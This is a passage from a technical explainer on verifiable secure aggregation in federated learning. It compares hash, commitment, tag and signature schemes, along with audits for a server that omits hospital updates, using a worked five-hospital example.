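In Guo's repair, the clients hash their *masked* updates. Each hospital adds a personal mask to its masked value from the pairwise scheme (82, 33, 75, 77 and 58): 20 for A, 50 for B, 10 for C, 35 for D and 70 for E. Masked values are still modulo 100 and hashes modulo 101.

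| Hospital | Update | Masked value it sends | Hash of the masked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 83 | 66 |
| C | 5 | 85 | 62 |
| D | 7 | 12 | 56 |
| E | 3 | 28 | 80 |
| Combined | 25 | 10 | 14 |

The protocol runs in this order:

1. The clients exchange signed public keys. Each then commits to the secrets that generate its masks, signs the commitments, and splits the secrets into pieces for the other clients in case it drops out.
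2. Each client sends its masked update and a signed hash of it. The server adds the masked updates and returns the masked total, 10, with everyone's hashes.
3. Each client signs a record of the hashes and commitments it has received, including which clients dropped out. It continues only if enough other clients have signed the same record, so the server can't show different hospitals different lists.
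4. The clients open the commitments to their personal masks. For clients that have dropped out, the survivors supply the pieces needed to rebuild the missing secrets.
5. Each client compares the opened values with the commitments and subtracts the masks. The personal masks add up to 185, and 10 − 185 is 25 modulo 100.
6. Each client hashes the masked total and compares the result with the product of the hashes. Here 2<sup>10</sup> leaves 14, which matches. The clients can put this step off and check a batch of rounds together.

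D's published hash now depends on 12, a number that the server already holds and that looks random. When D opens its personal mask, anyone who knows the 12 can subtract 35 to get 77, but D's pairwise masks still cover that value. To make the hospitals arrive at 19, the server would have to announce a masked total of 4, whose hash is 16.

The commitments matter when a hospital helps the server. Suppose E could choose what to reveal at the end and gave its personal mask as 76 instead of 70. The hospitals would subtract 191 and get 19, although the masked total and all the hashes were correct. E commits to its secrets before anyone sees the masked total, so the others would notice the change.

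Guo proves the repaired protocol secure against a dishonest server that colludes with fewer than min(*t*, 2*t* − *N*) clients, where *t* is the threshold. For the proof, Guo assumes that the attacker can't recruit new clients partway through, that a client that drops out never returns, and that the signatures rely on a trusted public-key infrastructure. Korneev and Ramon found that almost all schemes for verifying the total assume that the clients at least follow the protocol.

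Guo describes the changes as moderate and says that the masked updates and the masked total still account for most of the traffic. But each masked entry is now a number modulo the size of the hash group, so it takes at least 128 bits at common security levels, compared with 16 bits in the 2016 secure-aggregation example. Clients would have to pack several parameters into each entry to avoid sending far more data.

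### What the repair leaves open

Guo lists several attacks that the repaired protocol doesn't prevent. For example, it doesn't prevent poisoning, because a client can send a false update with a hash that matches it.

Attackers can also learn something from a correct total by subtracting the updates of the clients they control. If A, B and E pool their figures, they can work out that C and D sent 12 between them. No check on the addition can prevent this, because the total is correct.

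The last gap is that the total can wrap around the modulus without changing the hash. If E sends 82, the total is 104, which is 4 modulo 100, and the hashes still match because 2<sup>104</sup> and 2<sup>4</sup> both leave a remainder of 16. In a real group the modulus is so large that honest updates never reach it, but a client can deliberately send a huge value. Guo suggests adding a *range proof*, which shows that a hidden number lies within given limits, but concedes that this would be inefficient.

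### e-SeaFL: commitments and assisting nodes

Another way to stop a hash from giving an update away is to mix in a random number, which turns the hash into a commitment that can still be combined with others. In the small example, D could publish 2<sup>7</sup> × 3<sup>r</sup>, where *r* is a random number that it keeps secret. If *r* is 2, the result is 41. An update of 5 with *r* = 60 also gives 41, as does every other possible update with a suitable *r*, so nobody can learn anything about the 7 from the 41 alone.

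Behnia, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2023) built the e-SeaFL protocol on commitments of this kind, extended to whole updates, in *Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning*. They considered VeriFL broken and thought that the repair, "if secure", might slow the protocol down.

e-SeaFL also changes who removes the masks. It adds a few *assisting nodes*, as few as two, and clients can take turns in the role. In a one-time setup, each client agrees on a secret seed with every node. In each round it derives masks from those seeds, adds them to its update, and sends the masked update and a commitment to the server. It sends each node only a short message that it is taking part. Each node adds up its masks for the clients that reported in and sends the sum to the server, which subtracts it. If a client drops out before reporting in, the nodes simply leave its masks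 out, and nobody has to rebuild a secret. The clients send their contributions in one go, whereas VerifyNet and VeriFL need four rounds of interaction per training round, by the count in PriVeriFL.

The updates stay private as long as one assisting node is honest. For 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, Behnia and colleagues measured e-SeaFL's aggregation as about five orders of magnitude faster than that of an existing protocol. The existing protocol protects privacy but doesn't check the total, so this result is little help in comparing e-SeaFL with VeriFL.

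The server returns a proof with the total, and each client tests whether the commitments combine into a commitment to the reported total. To make its commitment, each client multiplies its update by a secret number ρ and commits to the result. One assisting node generates ρ and sends it, encrypted, to every client. The server never receives it, and the definition of security against forgery assumes that the forger doesn't know it. Behnia and colleagues suggest that every node generate its own such number, so that the check doesn't depend on a single node.

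VeriFL's hash check uses only public values and signatures, so an outside auditor could repeat it. In e-SeaFL, only someone who holds ρ can check the total, and the consortium has to trust every hospital and assisting node not to pass ρ to the server.

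## Checking the total with secret tags

Several other schemes rely on a checking secret, as e-SeaFL does, but use it to avoid hashes and commitments. With its update, each client sends a *verification tag*, also called a message authentication code (MAC), which is a short value that the client computes from the update with a secret key.

The simplest kind is a *linear* tag, which takes only multiplication and addition. All the clients know a secret multiplier, α, and client *i* also has a secret key of its own, *K<sub>i</sub>*. For an update *x<sub>i</sub>* it sends the tag

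*K<sub>i</sub>* + α*x<sub>i</sub>*.

The server adds up the tags as well as the updates. Each client knows *K*, the sum of everyone's keys. If the server reports a total *X*, the sum of the tags must equal *K* + α*X*.

Let α be 7 for the five hospitals, and let their keys be 2, 9, 4, 1 and 6.

| Hospital | Update | Key | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 51 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 39 |
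| D | 7 | 1 | 50 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| Sum | 25 | 22 | 197 |

The formula gives 22 + 7 × 25 = 197, which matches the sum of the tags, so the hospitals accept 25. If the server reports 19, the formula gives 155 and they reject 19.

The server could also change the sum of the tags. To get 19 accepted, it would have to lower that sum by exactly 42, which is six times α, and it doesn't know α. Real schemes calculate modulo a large prime. If the prime is 2<sup>61</sup> − 1, a guess has about a one in two billion billion chance of being right. The modulus also lets the keys hide the updates. Any update could produce D's tag of 50, given a suitable key, so the server learns nothing from the tag about D's update of 7.

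### What a tag costs

If a client tags every parameter separately, it sends twice as many numbers. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) uses a single tag for the whole update instead. The clients share a list of secret numbers, one for each parameter. To make its tag, a client multiplies each entry of its update by the matching secret number and adds up the products.

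Suppose the hospitals' model has a second parameter, for which they send 1, 0, 2, 3 and 4, which total 10, and the secret numbers for the two parameters are 3 and 5. D's update is then (7, 3), and its tag is 3 × 7 + 5 × 3 = 36. The five tags are 17, 18, 25, 36 and 29. Their sum is 125, which equals the tag of the honest totals, 3 × 25 + 5 × 10. These tags contain no *K<sub>i</sub>* to hide the update, so Zhou's clients split each tag between two servers that must not cooperate.

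Tags are also quicker to compute than hashes. VeriFL's hash takes one exponentiation per parameter, and for a 16-bit value the textbook method needs up to 30 multiplications in a large group. A tag takes one ordinary multiplication and one addition. In Zhou's tests with 20,000 parameters, a client needed 18 milliseconds to prepare its message and 9.5 milliseconds to check the total. But as with e-SeaFL, nobody without the secret can repeat the check.

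### One secret for every client

*Efficient Verifiable Protocol for Privacy Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Eltaras et al., 2023) uses tags of the form *K<sub>i</sub>* + α*x<sub>i</sub>* in a protocol for organisations. The protocol adds *auxiliary nodes*, which help to generate the keys but send no updates. Bodies such as hospitals or banks run these nodes.

*On the Completeness of Verifiable Secure Aggregation in the Presence of Dropouts* (Zarinjouei, 2023) describes how the clients get their secrets. Each node draws a random number and sends it, encrypted, to every client, and the clients add these numbers to get α. If two nodes drew 3 and 4, the hospitals would get their α of 7. Each client also agrees on a secret subkey with every node, and the sum of its subkeys is its *K<sub>i</sub>*. Each node adds up the subkeys it holds and sends the sum to the clients, who use these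 sums to compute *K*. Zarinjouei changed when this last step happens, because in the original version a dropout made honest clients reject a correct total.

At the end, every hospital knows that α is 7 and *K* is 22, but only D knows D's key, unless all the nodes pool their subkeys. If E passes α to the server, D's key still hides D's update. But the server can work out that a false total of 19 needs a tag sum of 155, and the other four hospitals will accept that total.

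The check therefore depends on the least careful holder of α. An intruder in one hospital's network could copy the number without anyone there noticing, so the check can fail even if every hospital is honest. By Guo's bound, the repaired version of VeriFL withstands two colluding hospitals out of five if the threshold is four, while a check that depends on a shared α withstands none. Five hospitals that know one another might accept this weakness if their only worry is the outside contractor who runs the server, but it would be hard to justify for thousands of phones.

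### VFL: hiding the check in a curve

A client can also build the check into the encoded update. Fu and colleagues did this in VFL using *polynomial interpolation*, which works because exactly one straight line passes through two given points, one parabola through three, and so on.

A version with straight lines shows the idea. A key generator gives the hospitals the secret positions 1, 2, 5 and 6. It also gives each hospital a check value, which can be its key from above, and tells all of them that the check values add up to 22. Each hospital draws the line whose height is its update at position 1 and its check value at position 2. It sends the server only the line's heights at positions 5 and 6.

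| Hospital | Position 1 (update) | Position 2 (check value) | Position 5 (sent) | Position 6 (sent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −4 | −6 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 1 | −17 | −23 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Sum | 25 | 22 | 13 | 10 |

The server adds up each of the last two columns and returns 13 and 10. Each hospital draws the line through those two heights and finds the expected 22 at position 2 and the total, 25, at position 1. If the server returns 12 instead of 13, the height at position 2 is 18, so the hospitals reject the result. The server can't read the total because it doesn't know the positions. Fu and colleagues wanted to hide the total from the server because they regard the finished model as the participants' property.

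In the full scheme, a client first masks its update with pairwise masks, then splits each masked entry into at least two random parts and puts all the parts and the check value on one curve. The client packs the curve's heights into a single number to send less data.

Checking takes the same time however many clients there are. For a network with 1,192,202 parameters and 20 clients, Fu and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds, against 14.6 seconds for an earlier scheme whose checking time grows with the number of clients. After 400 rounds the model's accuracy was about 94%, compared with 95% for ordinary federated learning.

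VFL's resistance to collusion covers privacy but not verification. Fu and colleagues criticise two earlier schemes because all their participants hold the same decryption key, which one participant could give to the server. They prove that in VFL, up to *n* − 2 of *n* participants (three of the five hospitals) can collude with the server without exposing anyone else's update, because each pair of clients has its own masks. But their proof that the server can't forge a total assumes the server doesn't know the secret positions, which every participant knows. As Gao, Luo and colleagues (2023) point out in *VCD-FL*, verification fails if a colluding client leaks them.

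### VerSA and LVSA

VFL depends on a key generator that everyone trusts. *VerSA* (2023), which Hahn and colleagues designed for phones, needs no trusted setup between the clients to verify the total. The server proves the total and the clients check it using only a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. In the team's experiments, this was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. Zhou classes VerSA's check as a linear MAC.

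Hahn and colleagues' attack on an earlier scheme recovered 98% of the clients' encrypted models within 21 hours. Zhou mentions "known issues" in VerSA's protocol, so anyone considering it should look for a corrected version. Zhou also lists VerSA among the schemes that assume clients follow the protocol.

*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (Li, Zhang and Du, 2025) describes LVSA, in which clients compute the same kind of tag as Zhou's, but with public random numbers instead of a secret multiplier. They send the tags to an auxiliary node, which adds them up, so the server can't change them. The clients must trust the node not to collude with the server.

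The EEG study adapts this idea, replacing the node with an "auxiliary notary" and using five tags per update. The notary publishes the random numbers at the start of each round, before the server announces a total, so a dishonest server could use them to choose a false one. For this reason the team calls the mechanism lightweight consistency checking and doesn't claim full protection against a malicious server. VeriFL avoids the problem when it checks several rounds together, because a client picks its multipliers only after the server has reported. The notary's tags may also reveal a little about the updates.

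With ten clients and a model of 60,034 parameters, 100 rounds took 1.4% longer with the notary than with secure aggregation alone, but the protocol's traffic nearly doubled, from 248 to 491 megabytes. The tags account for very little of the increase, since five of them take up about 40 bytes. The increase is about 244 kilobytes per client per round, roughly the size of one copy of the summed update, which every client needs in order to check it.

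### Leaked keys and old rounds

VerifyNet's check combines a homomorphic hash with a keyed function, so it too depends on keys that the server mustn't learn. The 2025 preprint *Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* identifies two weaknesses in VerifyNet and confirms both by experiment.

One flaw in VerifyNet was its low tolerance for collusion. It relied on the server not having the clients' shared keys, but a malicious server could obtain them and forge data. The repaired scheme prevents this by randomising how it generates the keys for the homomorphic hash.

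The other weakness involved reusing values from old rounds. With linear tags, if the hospitals kept the same α and keys for a second round, the total 25 and the tag sum 197 would pass again, whatever the hospitals had sent in that round. VerifyNet relied on old verification values being useless in a new round, but a server could combine material from several past rounds. The repaired scheme generates fresh values for each round with the standard cipher AES in counter mode.

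Both repairs are cheap. With 500 clients and 5,000 parameters each, they added 0.576% to VerifyNet's computation and 3.46% to its traffic.

Secret check values have also failed in verifiable homomorphic encryption, a related field in which a server computes on encrypted data. In *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, Cheon and Jang (2025) forged results that passed the checks of several published schemes.

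### A separate key for each client

Clients don't have to share a checking secret. Bottoni and colleagues use *multi-key homomorphic authenticators*, a kind of digital signature that can be added up. Each client has a private key for signing and a public key for checking, which it posts on a public bulletin board.

In each round, a client masks its update for the server and signs the unmasked version. The server adds up the masked updates and combines the signatures into one. The combined signature is valid only for the correct total and the public keys of the clients who contributed. If the server changes the total, or adds a signature from a key that isn't on the board, the check fails. The scheme is also *context-hiding*, meaning that the combined signature reveals nothing about the individual updates beyond what the total reveals.

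A trusted party generates the public parameters once and can then go offline. Each pair of clients still shares a secret for the masks, but the check needs no shared secret, so an auditor with the public keys can repeat it.

Signing is slower than computing a linear tag. For a million parameters, a client on a virtual machine with 32 processors took 2.8 seconds to sign and about 10 milliseconds to verify. The server needed 15 milliseconds to combine the signatures of 1,000 clients. Each update needs ten signatures of 0.28 kilobytes, so the extra traffic is negligible.

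Signatures of this kind work on whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates. Models rounded to four decimal places were as accurate as those trained without the protocol, but rounding to two reduced accuracy on the CIFAR image set from 79% to 10%.

TACITA (IACR, 2025) also combines signatures that clients make with separate keys. Each client sends a single message of constant size, and the protocol tolerates dropouts, but it needs a public-key infrastructure.

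Separate keys may not protect against collusion. Bottoni and colleagues argue that the server can't forge a signature without the private keys, but they consider a malicious server acting alone. A colluding client has a private key and can sign any value. Zhou considers verification infeasible once the server colludes with clients, because they can pass off forged values as legitimate updates. Zhou therefore claims only privacy for the scheme in that case.

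### Committing before the total is known

Gao and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with VCD-FL. It keeps a check like VFL's, with secret positions on a curve, and adds a second one that doesn't depend on a shared secret:

1. Before uploading anything, each client sends all the others a commitment to its update.
2. The clients upload their encoded updates, and the server returns the total.
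3. Each client then draws a list of random numbers and broadcasts it. The sum of these lists is the challenge.
4. Each client combines the challenge with the commitments and, separately, with the reported total. The two results must match.

If the clients broadcast their lists simultaneously and at least one client is honest, nobody can predict the challenge. According to the paper's analysis, the clients will therefore detect a forged total even if all but one of them collude with the server.

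Zhou disagrees with Gao and colleagues less than it seems, because they are discussing different attacks. As Zhou says, no check on the addition will detect a false update that E submits at the start. VCD-FL's commitments, like VeriFL's, are meant to stop the server's helpers from changing their figures later to fit a false total.

The two checks together also hint at what went wrong. If both fail, Gao and colleagues treat the server as merely lazy, for instance because it skipped some updates. If the curve check passes but the challenge fails, they conclude that a client helped the server. A consortium would then need to look for a leak among its own members as well as replace the contractor.

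VCD-FL needs a trusted authority to hand out the masks' seeds and the secret positions without leaking them. To save computation, it computes the commitment with a simple matrix multiplication instead of an established cryptographic construction. A consortium would want an independent cryptographer to examine that choice before relying on it.

It is faster than VFL because it puts a group of parameters on each curve, while VFL uses a separate curve for every parameter. For 100,000 parameters, Gao and colleagues measured 20.4 seconds to encode an update, compared with 96.9 seconds for VFL, and 1.6 seconds to decode and check the total, compared with 8.7 seconds for VFL.

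These times are useful only for comparing the two schemes. Fu and colleagues reported that VFL encoded nearly 1.2 million parameters in 1.4 seconds, using curves one degree lower. Per parameter, VFL took about 800 times as long in the later tests, so the implementations must have been very different. A consortium would need to time any of these schemes on its own machines.

### Proofs that assume an obedient server

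Some schemes have verification tags and a security proof, but the proof doesn't cover a server that falsifies the total. *V-MHESA* (2025), from Konkuk University in Seoul, has clients tag a small random selection of their parameters. The tags depend on a random value that the clients share and the server never receives. The server adds up the tags, and each client checks them against the new model with simple arithmetic.

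The paper gives server misbehaviour as one reason for such a check. But its security analysis, including the part on forged tags, assumes an honest-but-curious server, which computes the total correctly. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether a dishonest server could get the hospitals to accept a false total of 19.

The tags can still be useful. One of the paper's stated goals is to let clients confirm that the model they receive is the one the server generated. That covers transmission errors and outsiders who tamper with the connection, but not a server that generated the wrong model.

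## Telling an omitted update from a client that dropped out

The hash and tag checks compare a total with the contributions of the clients on a list, and the server normally supplies the list. If it leaves hospital D off, the hospitals accept a total of 18, because it matches the other four hashes. They are right to accept it, since D's connection may have failed. When the clients are phones, dropouts are so common that a protocol that rejected every total with a client missing would rarely finish a round.

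### The same messages in both cases

If D's network goes down just after the hospitals have exchanged keys, D never sends its 7. A dishonest server could instead receive the 7 and delete it. A, B, C and E get the same four names, the same four hashes and the same total in both cases, so any check of those messages that accepts a dropout also accepts an omission. A stronger hash wouldn't help, because the server has added the four remaining values correctly and the hospitals still don't know whether D sent anything.

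*FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which each client sends a single message per round, encrypted so that the server can add updates without reading them. Its main guarantee is *authenticity*, meaning that a malicious server can't pass off a manipulated result. The paper first defines authenticity for full participation, where every client contributes. It then relaxes the definition to allow for dropouts, because nobody can distinguish an adversarial omission from a legitimate dropout. Under the relaxed definition, a valid total may cover only some of the clients.

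Unlike the other clients, D knows that it sent the 7, but it would struggle to prove it. The server's operator can claim that the message never arrived or came after the deadline. A signed receipt would settle the dispute, but a dishonest server wouldn't issue one, and a bad connection could also explain why D has no receipt.

If the server falsely reports that D dropped out, D's update stays private because the other clients will help remove only one of its two masks. The survey *Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes another design, in which the remaining clients jointly encrypt a zero on behalf of the missing one so that the server can decrypt the sum. In either design, D contributes nothing to the total, whether it dropped out or the server omitted its update.

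### What a threshold permits

Guo defines security for the repaired VeriFL protocol by comparison with an imaginary trusted party that receives every client's update and adds them up. The proof shows that, except with negligible probability, a dishonest server can achieve no more in the real protocol than it could if the trusted party did the addition.

Even with a trusted party, the server chooses which clients to include. It gives the trusted party a list that must name at least *t* clients, where *t* is the threshold, and everyone on the list must have submitted an update. The trusted party then adds up the updates of the named clients. The definition sets no condition on why a client is missing from the list.

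With 100 clients and a threshold of 70, the server can therefore leave out any 30, and the clients will accept the total. The last column of the table applies Guo's requirement that fewer than 2*t* − *N* of the *N* clients collude.

| Threshold (of 100 clients) | Dropouts the round survives | Omissions the definition permits | Colluding clients it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 49 | 1 |
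| 70 | 30 | 30 | 39 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 79 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The two middle columns are always equal because a protocol that tolerates a client dropping out can't rule out that the server omitted that client's update. If a vendor advertises tolerance for 30% dropout, its server could also ignore up to 30% of the clients without the protocol detecting it.

Losing the updates of 30 clients out of 100 can greatly affect a model. Severi and colleagues wiped out a model's accuracy on one category by blocking just ten well-chosen clients out of 60.

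Guo's definition also treats each round separately, so the server can leave out the same client every time. With five hospitals and a threshold of four, hospital D could be missing from all of training while every check passes.

Raising the threshold to the full number of clients prevents the server from leaving out a client and still completing the round, but it also means that a single lost connection stops the round. This is impractical for phones. A small consortium whose members mostly stay online might accept it and repeat a round when somebody is missing. A dishonest server could still stall the training by claiming that D hadn't answered, but the hospitals would notice that the round had failed.

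### When clients reject an honest total

A protocol can also raise a false alarm when a client drops out. This happened in EVP, the 2023 protocol from *Efficient Verifiable Protocol for Privacy Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*, in which clients tag their updates and auxiliary nodes help generate the keys.

In the tag example, the shared multiplier α was 7 and the five keys summed to 22. If D drops out after the keys are set but before it uploads, an honest server reports a total of 18 and a tag sum of 147. The remaining hospitals compute 22 + 7 × 18 = 148 and reject the result. The difference of 1 is D's key, which is still included in the 22 even though D's tag never arrived.

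Zarinjouei worked out that, in general, the two sides of the equation differ by the sum of the missing clients' keys. In the real protocol these keys are practically random numbers in a large range, so the chance that they add up to zero is negligible. Honest clients therefore reject nearly every correct total when a client drops out before uploading. A client that drops out after uploading doesn't cause this problem, because the server already has its tag.

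The analysis is self-published, but the original paper supports it. In EVP's step-by-step listing, each auxiliary node adds up its keys for all the clients that registered at the start. The server later adds up updates and tags only for the clients that are still online, and no step in between corrects the key. The paper states that the protocol handles dropouts "by default". This is true of the masks, because the nodes wait to hear who has uploaded and then send the server only those clients' masks, but it is not true of the key for the check. The paper's two security theorems concern privacy, and its experiments with dropouts measured running time, so neither would have exposed the problem.

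Zarinjouei's repair is to calculate the key after the clients upload. The nodes first learn which clients have uploaded, then add up only those clients' keys and send the encrypted sum to the clients. For the four remaining hospitals the key is 21, and 21 + 7 × 18 = 147, which matches. The repair adds a few short encryptions per round.

Before the repair, the hospitals would have rejected 18 from a server that had deliberately left D out, though they couldn't have told why the check had failed. After the repair, they accept 18 whether D dropped out or the server omitted its update, because the nodes take the list of contributors from the server. EVP's paper includes false information about dropouts among the threats that the protocol can handle. This is true for privacy, since a late update stays masked, but the nodes have no way to check the list.

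Accepting both is still the better choice for a federation in which connections often fail. If the check raises an alarm whenever a client loses its connection, people will soon stop investigating the alarms. Qin and colleagues say that VFL, whose clients also compare the result with a figure fixed in advance, is vulnerable to dropouts too.

### Agreeing on the list before unmasking

Clients can make the server commit to one record of who dropped out before it learns the total, but they can't ensure that the record is accurate. In the repaired VeriFL, clients sign this record before they unmask anything, and it needs at least *t* matching signatures.

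The signatures rule out two conflicting lists only if few enough clients collude with the server. With 100 clients, a threshold of 70 signatures and 39 colluders, the colluders can sign both lists, but honest clients sign only one. Each list would need 31 honest signatures, so two lists would need 62, and there are only 61 honest clients. With 40 colluders, each list would need only 30 of the 60 honest clients, so the server could get both signed. Guo's bound on collusion comes from this count.

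While the clients are signing, the server holds only masked values, so it can't work out the totals for several possible lists and then choose among them. It also can't obtain two totals, 25 with D and 18 without, and subtract them to find D's 7.

The hospitals' names aren't secret, so the server can still single out D and omit its update. But the hospitals now have a signed record that D was missing, which they can compare with D's own account. Five hospitals can do this by telephone. If D's network logs show a working connection in every round it supposedly missed, the consortium has good reason to question the operator, although it still has no proof.

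An absence is also stronger evidence of an omitted update if honest clients rarely drop out. In the repaired VeriFL, a client has to complete three exchanges with the server before its update counts, and it can lose its connection during any of them. FOVA's clients send one message per round. SealAgg, the 2026 design that avoids separate layers of hashes and proofs, has clients build checking values into their encrypted updates, which three servers then verify, so clients can disconnect as soon as they have uploaded. With fewer exchanges, an honest client has fewer chances to drop out, so a long run of absences is harder to blame on the network.

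### Keeping a record that the server can't edit

The hospitals would be better off still if they didn't depend on the server for the list. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, propose that federations keep a log to which entries can be added but never changed, such as a public blockchain or any authenticated record that the participants trust. Each round adds entries for the updates that clients submitted, the updates that the server admitted, the result of the aggregation and the final model. The clients record their own submissions, so an omitted update is listed among the submissions but not among the admitted updates.

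The framework separates two claims that are often blurred together as "verified". A *correct admission set* means that the server has neither added nor omitted anyone under a published rule, which may let it refuse some updates that look suspicious. *Correct aggregation* means that the server has properly combined the updates it admitted. A report of 18 from A, B, C and E is correctly aggregated, but its admission set is incorrect if D submitted a valid update.

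Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 systems that rely on zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware. Ten cover correct aggregation, but only two cover the admission set. The work required doesn't explain the difference, because checking the admission set grows with the number of clients, while checking the aggregation grows with the number of clients times the size of the model. On the team's own rough scale of how easy each claim is to implement, the admission set scores 4.5 out of 5 and the aggregation 2.

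The review excludes schemes such as VerifyNet and VFL, partly because they have no mechanism for tying the total to a declared set of contributors. According to the review, designers can't extend these schemes to cover the admission set without adding another mechanism.

A log doesn't completely remove the ambiguity. To save space or protect privacy, it may hold only a commitment to D's update, while D sends the update itself to the server separately. The server's operator can then claim that the update never arrived. If the log holds the whole masked update, the operator can't claim this, because anyone can see that the data was available. Storing whole updates for a model with millions of parameters takes a lot of space, though five hospitals with one shared archive could probably manage it. The remaining weak point is whoever runs the archive, who must be independent of the server's operator.

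### Audits by a client the server can't identify

Qin and colleagues (2026) let a client test whether its own update has left a trace in the new model. The trace is a backdoor, the same kind of hidden behaviour that attackers plant, but weak, private and meant to disappear.

The method works as follows:

1. During setup, each client chooses a private trigger, a patch of 2 × 2 pixels with its own position and colour, and a label to go with it. It stamps the patch on some of its own pictures. For example, it might add a red square to pictures of dogs and label them "bird".
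2. Each client also receives a secret number that determines in which rounds it is the auditor. Exactly one client audits each round, and the server doesn't know which.
3. The auditor trains on its normal data, then calculates the further change that would teach the model its trigger. It multiplies this change by ten and adds it to its update.
4. The server aggregates as usual. Since it sees only masked updates, it can't tell the auditor's from the rest.
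5. The auditor tests the new global model on its stamped pictures. If the model gives the secret label for at least 70% of them, the auditor accepts the round.

The multiplication in step 3 is necessary because averaging over *n* clients shrinks the added change to 1/*n* of its size. The trace then fades through *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose behaviour that further training doesn't reinforce. This keeps one round's trace from confusing the next audit. At the end, each institution trains its copy of the model a little longer on clean data to remove what is left of the trace.

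Most omissions go unnoticed in any single round, since only one client is checking. If the server leaves out a fraction ρ of the clients, the auditor is among them with probability ρ. Over *k* such rounds, the chance that at least one audit fails is

1 − (1 − ρ)<sup>k</sup>.

If the chance of detecting cheating in any one round is ρ = 0.1, a server that cheats in every round has a 65% chance of being caught within ten rounds and a 99.997% chance within 100. A server that cheats in only one round has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

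The formula treats the rounds as independent draws, but the schedule is a rotation in which every client audits once in *n* rounds, so the formula understates the chance of catching a server that always leaves out the same client. If the server omitted D for five rounds in a row, D's turn would come up in one of them, and detection would be certain as long as the test itself worked. The formula would give only 67%. The calculation also assumes that the schedule stays secret and that the server's choices don't depend on it. The consortium has to trust either a dealer or a secure shuffling protocol to hand out the secret numbers at the start.

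The team tested the method on three standard image datasets, with both similar and differing data across clients. With an honest server, the auditor's success rate on its stamped pictures stayed above the 70% threshold. When the server omitted the auditor's update, the rate fell to about 10%. This wide gap makes a false alarm from normal variation between rounds unlikely in these settings. In other rounds and on other clients' triggers, the rate stayed below the threshold, and the final models were about as accurate as those trained without audits.

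In one simulation, the server left out 10% of the clients in 50 randomly chosen rounds out of 100. On average, the auditor would be among the omitted clients in five of those 50 rounds, so about 45 falsified rounds would pass their audits. The consortium would learn that the server had cheated, but not how often, and it would have to suspect every round that passed.

The main attraction of the audits is speed. Qin and colleagues compared them with LightVeriFL and with a two-server protocol that two of the researchers had helped design in 2024. The table gives the number of seconds that checking adds to each round.

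| Model | Inclusion audit | LightVeriFL | Two-server protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.39 | 38.56 | 274.32 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 0.67 | 517.39 | 1,800.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.03 | 1,934.16 | Did not finish |

For ResNet-18, a mid-sized image model, the audit was about 1,900 times as fast as LightVeriFL, whose clients must hash every parameter. The audits also add no traffic, but this is a small advantage because the other two protocols add only 1.31 and 0.9 kilobytes per round.

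The comparison is a little unfair to LightVeriFL, because the two methods check different things. LightVeriFL's clients verify the total in every round but can't detect an omission that looks like a dropout. An audit checks for one client's update and doesn't verify the sum. The experiments tested only omission, so they don't show how the audit would perform if the server changed the weights or added invented clients. A consortium that could run both would gain more from doing so than from choosing the faster one.

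A failed audit is also weaker evidence than a failed hash check. Qin and colleagues call it "empirical evidence" that the server omitted the auditor's update or tampered with it, and the auditor can't tell which. The trace would also be missing if the upload got lost on the way, so the auditor can't tell omission from dropout unless it knows that the upload arrived. Only the auditor can run the test at that moment, so if D announces that its audit has failed, the others must take its word or ask it to reveal its trigger. Even then they can't be sure that D ever put the trigger into its update, so a hospital with a grudge against the contractor could falsely report a failure.

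Some consortia will also dislike deliberately teaching a medical model something false, even for a few rounds. The tests cover only small image classifiers, and patient records or text would need another kind of trigger. Filters against poisoning try to catch updates with boosted backdoors, so the audits may not work alongside such filters.

### Moving clients between aggregators

A federation with several aggregators can limit the harm from omissions without identifying them. In *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators*, Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues (2026) consider aggregators that may behave in any way, including falling silent or ignoring selected clients. They also assume that messages can take arbitrarily long, which makes omissions even harder to tell from dropouts because nobody can set a deadline after which silence counts as a dropout.

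One protocol divides the clients into groups and assigns each group to an aggregator. If the assignment were fixed, a client in a dishonest aggregator's group might never have its updates included. So the protocol reshuffles all the clients every round, using a public hash function with the round number as its input. Anyone can recompute the assignment, and no aggregator can influence it.

Suppose one of four aggregators is dishonest. Four is the minimum here because the protocol needs at least 3*t* + 1 aggregators to withstand *t* dishonest ones. In any round, a client has a one in four chance of being assigned to the dishonest aggregator. If the assignments behave like independent random draws, the chance of this happening five rounds in a row is 1 in 1,024. The dishonest aggregator can still ignore the clients assigned to it, but each client loses only about a quarter of its rounds.

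The honest aggregators also leave clients out. Each waits for a certain number of updates, then uses only some of those it has received, choosing updates from the clients it has included least often so far. Without this rule, clients with fast connections would dominate the model. In the team's experiments, the rule led to roughly equal participation among the faster clients, even when delays varied between clients. That result doesn't cover the slowest clients, whose absence is also the easiest to explain away.

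This approach suits large federations. Del Pozzo and colleagues expect several hundred clients per aggregator, and each group must be large enough to hide its members' individual updates. Five hospitals are too few to fill four such groups, so they would have to rely on an agreed list, a shared log or audits instead.

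## Checking that every counted client is real

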